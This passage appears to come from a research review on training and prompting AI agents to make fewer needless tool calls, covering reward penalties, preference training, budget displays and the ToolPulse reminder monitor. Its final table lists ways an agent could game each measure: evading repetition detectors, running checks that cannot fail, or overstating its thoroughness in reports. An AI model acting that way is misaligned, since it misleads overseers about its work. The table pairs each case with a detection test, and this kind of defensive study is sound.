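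OTC's formula can also discourage a useful search. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of being right from memory and one search would guarantee a right answer, its average reward is 0.90 for answering at once and 0.87 for searching. Training therefore favours skipping the search, even though searching would prevent every error.

*AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that OTC lowered accuracy by 14.2 per cent. The figure matches a fall from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent in Wang and colleagues' own results for a small model on AIME 2024. The exam has 30 problems, so that fall is equivalent to one problem, and AdaTIR's gain of 6.6 points on the same exam is equivalent to two problems.

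Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, weaken the penalty when the agent finds a question hard. They make 16 attempts at each question and forbid tools in at least two, so that training can reveal whether the model manages alone. The reward for an attempt is

[ d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(m − n)) ] × R

where R is the ordinary reward, *d* is the share of attempts that failed, *m* is the number of calls in this attempt, *n* is the fewest in any correct one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, consider a correct attempt that makes two calls more than necessary. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, it keeps 24 per cent of its reward. If only two succeed, it keeps 89 per cent.

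This also protects the early stage of training, when most attempts fail. Chen and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty made little difference in roughly the first 25 steps. Later, a moderate penalty improved performance and a very strong one reduced accuracy.

Across nine sets of questions, their 7B model made 18 per cent fewer calls than one trained with plain GRPO, and its average score rose from about 54 to 58. Their method also changes how much weight training gives to individual words, so removing only the penalty is a better test of its effect. Without it, searches on one set of factual questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, and the score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. The penalty therefore removed searches that were not helping on average.

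The training did much less to reduce needless calculations. The trained model still made 1.01 tool calls per grade-school problem, although the original model solved 90.2 per cent of those problems without tools. One possible reason is that the tool-free attempts came with a prompt forbidding tools, so the model may have learned to work without them only when told to.

Ye and colleagues instead set a budget of calls for each task before training begins, so the target doesn't fall as the agent makes fewer calls. An AI judge estimates the budget from a successful run and lists the evidence that the task requires. The cost of a run is

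(calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of the required evidence not found

so a repeated call counts twice, and a run without any calls costs a full budget even if its answer is right. A failed run earns some credit for the evidence it found. Users can choose low or high effort with a tag in the prompt.

They trained models of three sizes and tested each at both effort levels. On GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several tools, the trained model made fewer calls and succeeded more often than the original in five of the six combinations of size and effort. In the sixth, it succeeded as often as the original with 58.6 per cent fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the 4B and 27B models kept or improved their success rates, but the 9B model lost accuracy at both effort levels. A model trained with a reward designed to protect necessary calls can therefore still learn to skip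 some of them.

### Training on pairs of correct answers

Developers can also reduce tool calls without penalizing each one. Zeng and colleagues collected pairs of correct solutions to the same grade-school problem, one with zero or one tool call and the other with far more. They then used direct preference optimization to make the solution with fewer calls more likely relative to the other.

Tool calls fell by 82.8 per cent for ReTool-32B, the heaviest tool user in the earlier comparison, and its average accuracy rose by 3 points. For Qwen3-8B, calls fell by 22.7 per cent and average accuracy rose by 1 point. ReTool-32B cut its calls most where it needed the tool least, from 2.5 to 0.5 per grade-school problem but only from 3.1 to 2.5 per problem on AIME 2025, and its accuracy improved on both. Qwen3-8B's results were less consistent. Its accuracy fell from 43.3 to 33.3 per cent on AIME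 2024 and rose from 26.7 to 33.3 per cent on AIME 2025, though each exam has too few problems for either change to be reliable.

The pairs contain only correct answers, so they include no case where skipping a call led to a mistake. This may be harmless for grade-school arithmetic, but the same method could train a coding agent to treat tests as optional. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) points out that models make too few calls as well as too many. A safer set of pairs would include tasks where only the run with the extra check succeeded.

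Encouraging an agent to think before it acts might also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned longer before acting made fewer tool calls, and that over 70 per cent of those calls succeeded. However, the longer reasoning may not have caused these results, because better agents may both reason longer and use tools well. A call can also succeed without being necessary.

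### Showing an agent its budget

Changing a deployed agent's instructions is easier than retraining it, but prompts that discouraged tool use in general also removed useful calls. Telling coding agents not to write new tests made no measurable difference to how many tasks they solved.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara, tried giving agents information instead. After each tool result, a display lists how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. The agent also gets a short guide to using its budget. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions.

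| Limit per tool | Budget shown | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the last row matches the accuracy of the first with 40.4 per cent fewer searches and a 31.3 per cent lower cost. But those savings came from the lower limit, because when both agents had a limit of 10, the one that saw its budget searched slightly more and cost about 30 per cent more. Seeing the budget seems to have helped the agent choose better actions rather than take fewer.

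The display also helped when the limit was 100, raising accuracy from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues believe that agents often stop too early because they don't know how much budget remains. Their fuller system adds planning and a step that checks each proposed answer against the clues in the question. Cutting that check to save money would have been a mistake, because accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 18.7 to 15.4 per cent without it.

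### Interrupting an agent that repeats itself

Software around the agent can also monitor it for signs of trouble. Disabling search after five useless results raised scores in the failing-tool experiment, but it also cut off tools that would have recovered. A reminder is less restrictive because the agent can ignore it.

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tested reminders with ToolPulse, a program that inspects every call before and after it runs. Three of its triggers concern repetition:

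- *Repetition* means three identical calls in a row.
- A *cycle* means the same sequence of at least three kinds of action, such as read, edit and test, three times in a row.
- *Fixation* means that three successive stretches of the run look nearly alike in features such as the tools used, the length of the output and the presence of errors.

Three models attempted 90 bug-fixing tasks, once without help and once with each of four kinds of message. An AI judge read the surrounding steps to decide whether each cycle or fixation was a real problem. Repetition counted as a real problem by definition.

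| Pattern | Times flagged | Valid | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 164 | By definition | 80 of 164 |
| Cycle | 48 | 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Fixation | 1,841 | 1,134 | 715 of 1,134 |

About four in ten warnings about cycles and fixation were false alarms or unclear cases. When agents stopped a cycle or fixation, they nearly always made a real change of approach. Repetition was more persistent. In 60 of the 80 cases where agents stopped repeating themselves, they started again later in the same run.

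These figures don't show that the messages caused the agents to stop, because Yang and colleagues don't give matching rates for the runs without help. On three occasions in their pilot study, one model made the same call twice in a row, then moved on at the next step without any reminder.

The messages also had no clear effect on success. Agents repaired 101 of 270 cases without a message and between 99 and 105 with one, depending on the type of message. Most of the changes in token use were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A real change followed in 67.8 per cent of valid cases when the message was a short statement of what the agent was doing, 59.2 per cent when it added a standard suggestion, and 56.1 per cent when a second model wrote specific advice. The figure was 52.6 per cent when the agent got the same short statement packaged with the tool's output in a structured data format.

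Reminders can also disrupt sensible work. In one pilot task, the pytest testing program was missing. The agent without reminders installed it, while the agent with reminders first tried to write code that didn't need pytest and installed it only after more failures.

ToolPulse can also prompt a useful check. It flagged 86 attempts to edit a file that the agent had never opened. In 41 cases, the agent then read the file and either edited it again or left it alone. In 26 others, it dropped the edit without reading the file.

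### Grading results instead of visible effort

The measures above try to change what the agent does. Developers could also change what it gets credit for, but the effect of the following proposals on needless actions is unknown.

A grader could score the agent's result instead of its actions. For the booking patch, it could run its own tests and never see the agent's log. Useful checks would still improve the agent's score, because an agent that tests its work submits more correct patches, but running a passing test a fourth time would earn nothing. This works only if the grader can detect the failures that matter, so it would need to inspect the old bookings in the database as well as the web page. A separate monitor should still read the log for cheating and dangerous actions, but it should not award points for diligence.

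When a grader has to read the log, for example to judge whether a research report rests on real evidence, software could first remove step numbers, running times and exact repeats, while keeping every distinct result. This would stop the grader from rewarding a run for being long or marking down a difficult investigation for the same reason. A separate program could count the tool calls and deduct points for them.

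**Checks should be required only where a failure would do serious harm.** A 1-minute check that could prevent a 10,000-minute loss is worthwhile if it catches a fault more than once in 10,000 uses. If a fault would waste only 5 minutes, the check must catch a fault more than once in five uses. An agent should therefore have to confirm which bookings it will change before it edits a live database, but it should not have to run the full test suite after correcting a label. The list of required checks should also be short. Greenblatt found that a thorough checklist could take up so much of an agent's effort that the results got worse.

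### Satisfying a measure without improving

An agent can meet almost any of these measures without working better. For each measure, the table gives one way this could happen and a test that could detect it.

| Measure | Status | How an agent could satisfy it | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per call | Tested | Pack ten commands into one call, or guess | Count commands, and test on tasks that need a tool |
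| Preference for shorter correct runs | Tested | Skip calls on every task | Count missed checks on hard tasks |
| Visible budget | Tested | Spend the whole allowance regardless of need | Change the allowance and keep the task the same |
| Reminder after repetition | Tested | Alter a detail so that the calls no longer match | Compare what the calls return |
| Grading only the result | Proposed | Polish what the grader inspects and neglect the rest | Inspect parts of the result chosen at random |
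| Hidden step counts | Proposed | Describe its own thoroughness in the final message | Compare the message with the tool calls |
| Required checks | Proposed | Run a check that cannot fail | Plant known faults |

Planting faults is especially useful because it tests the check itself. If a developer plants 20 faults, a required test that catches 18 is working, but one that misses all 20 lets the agent meet the requirement without any protection against those faults.
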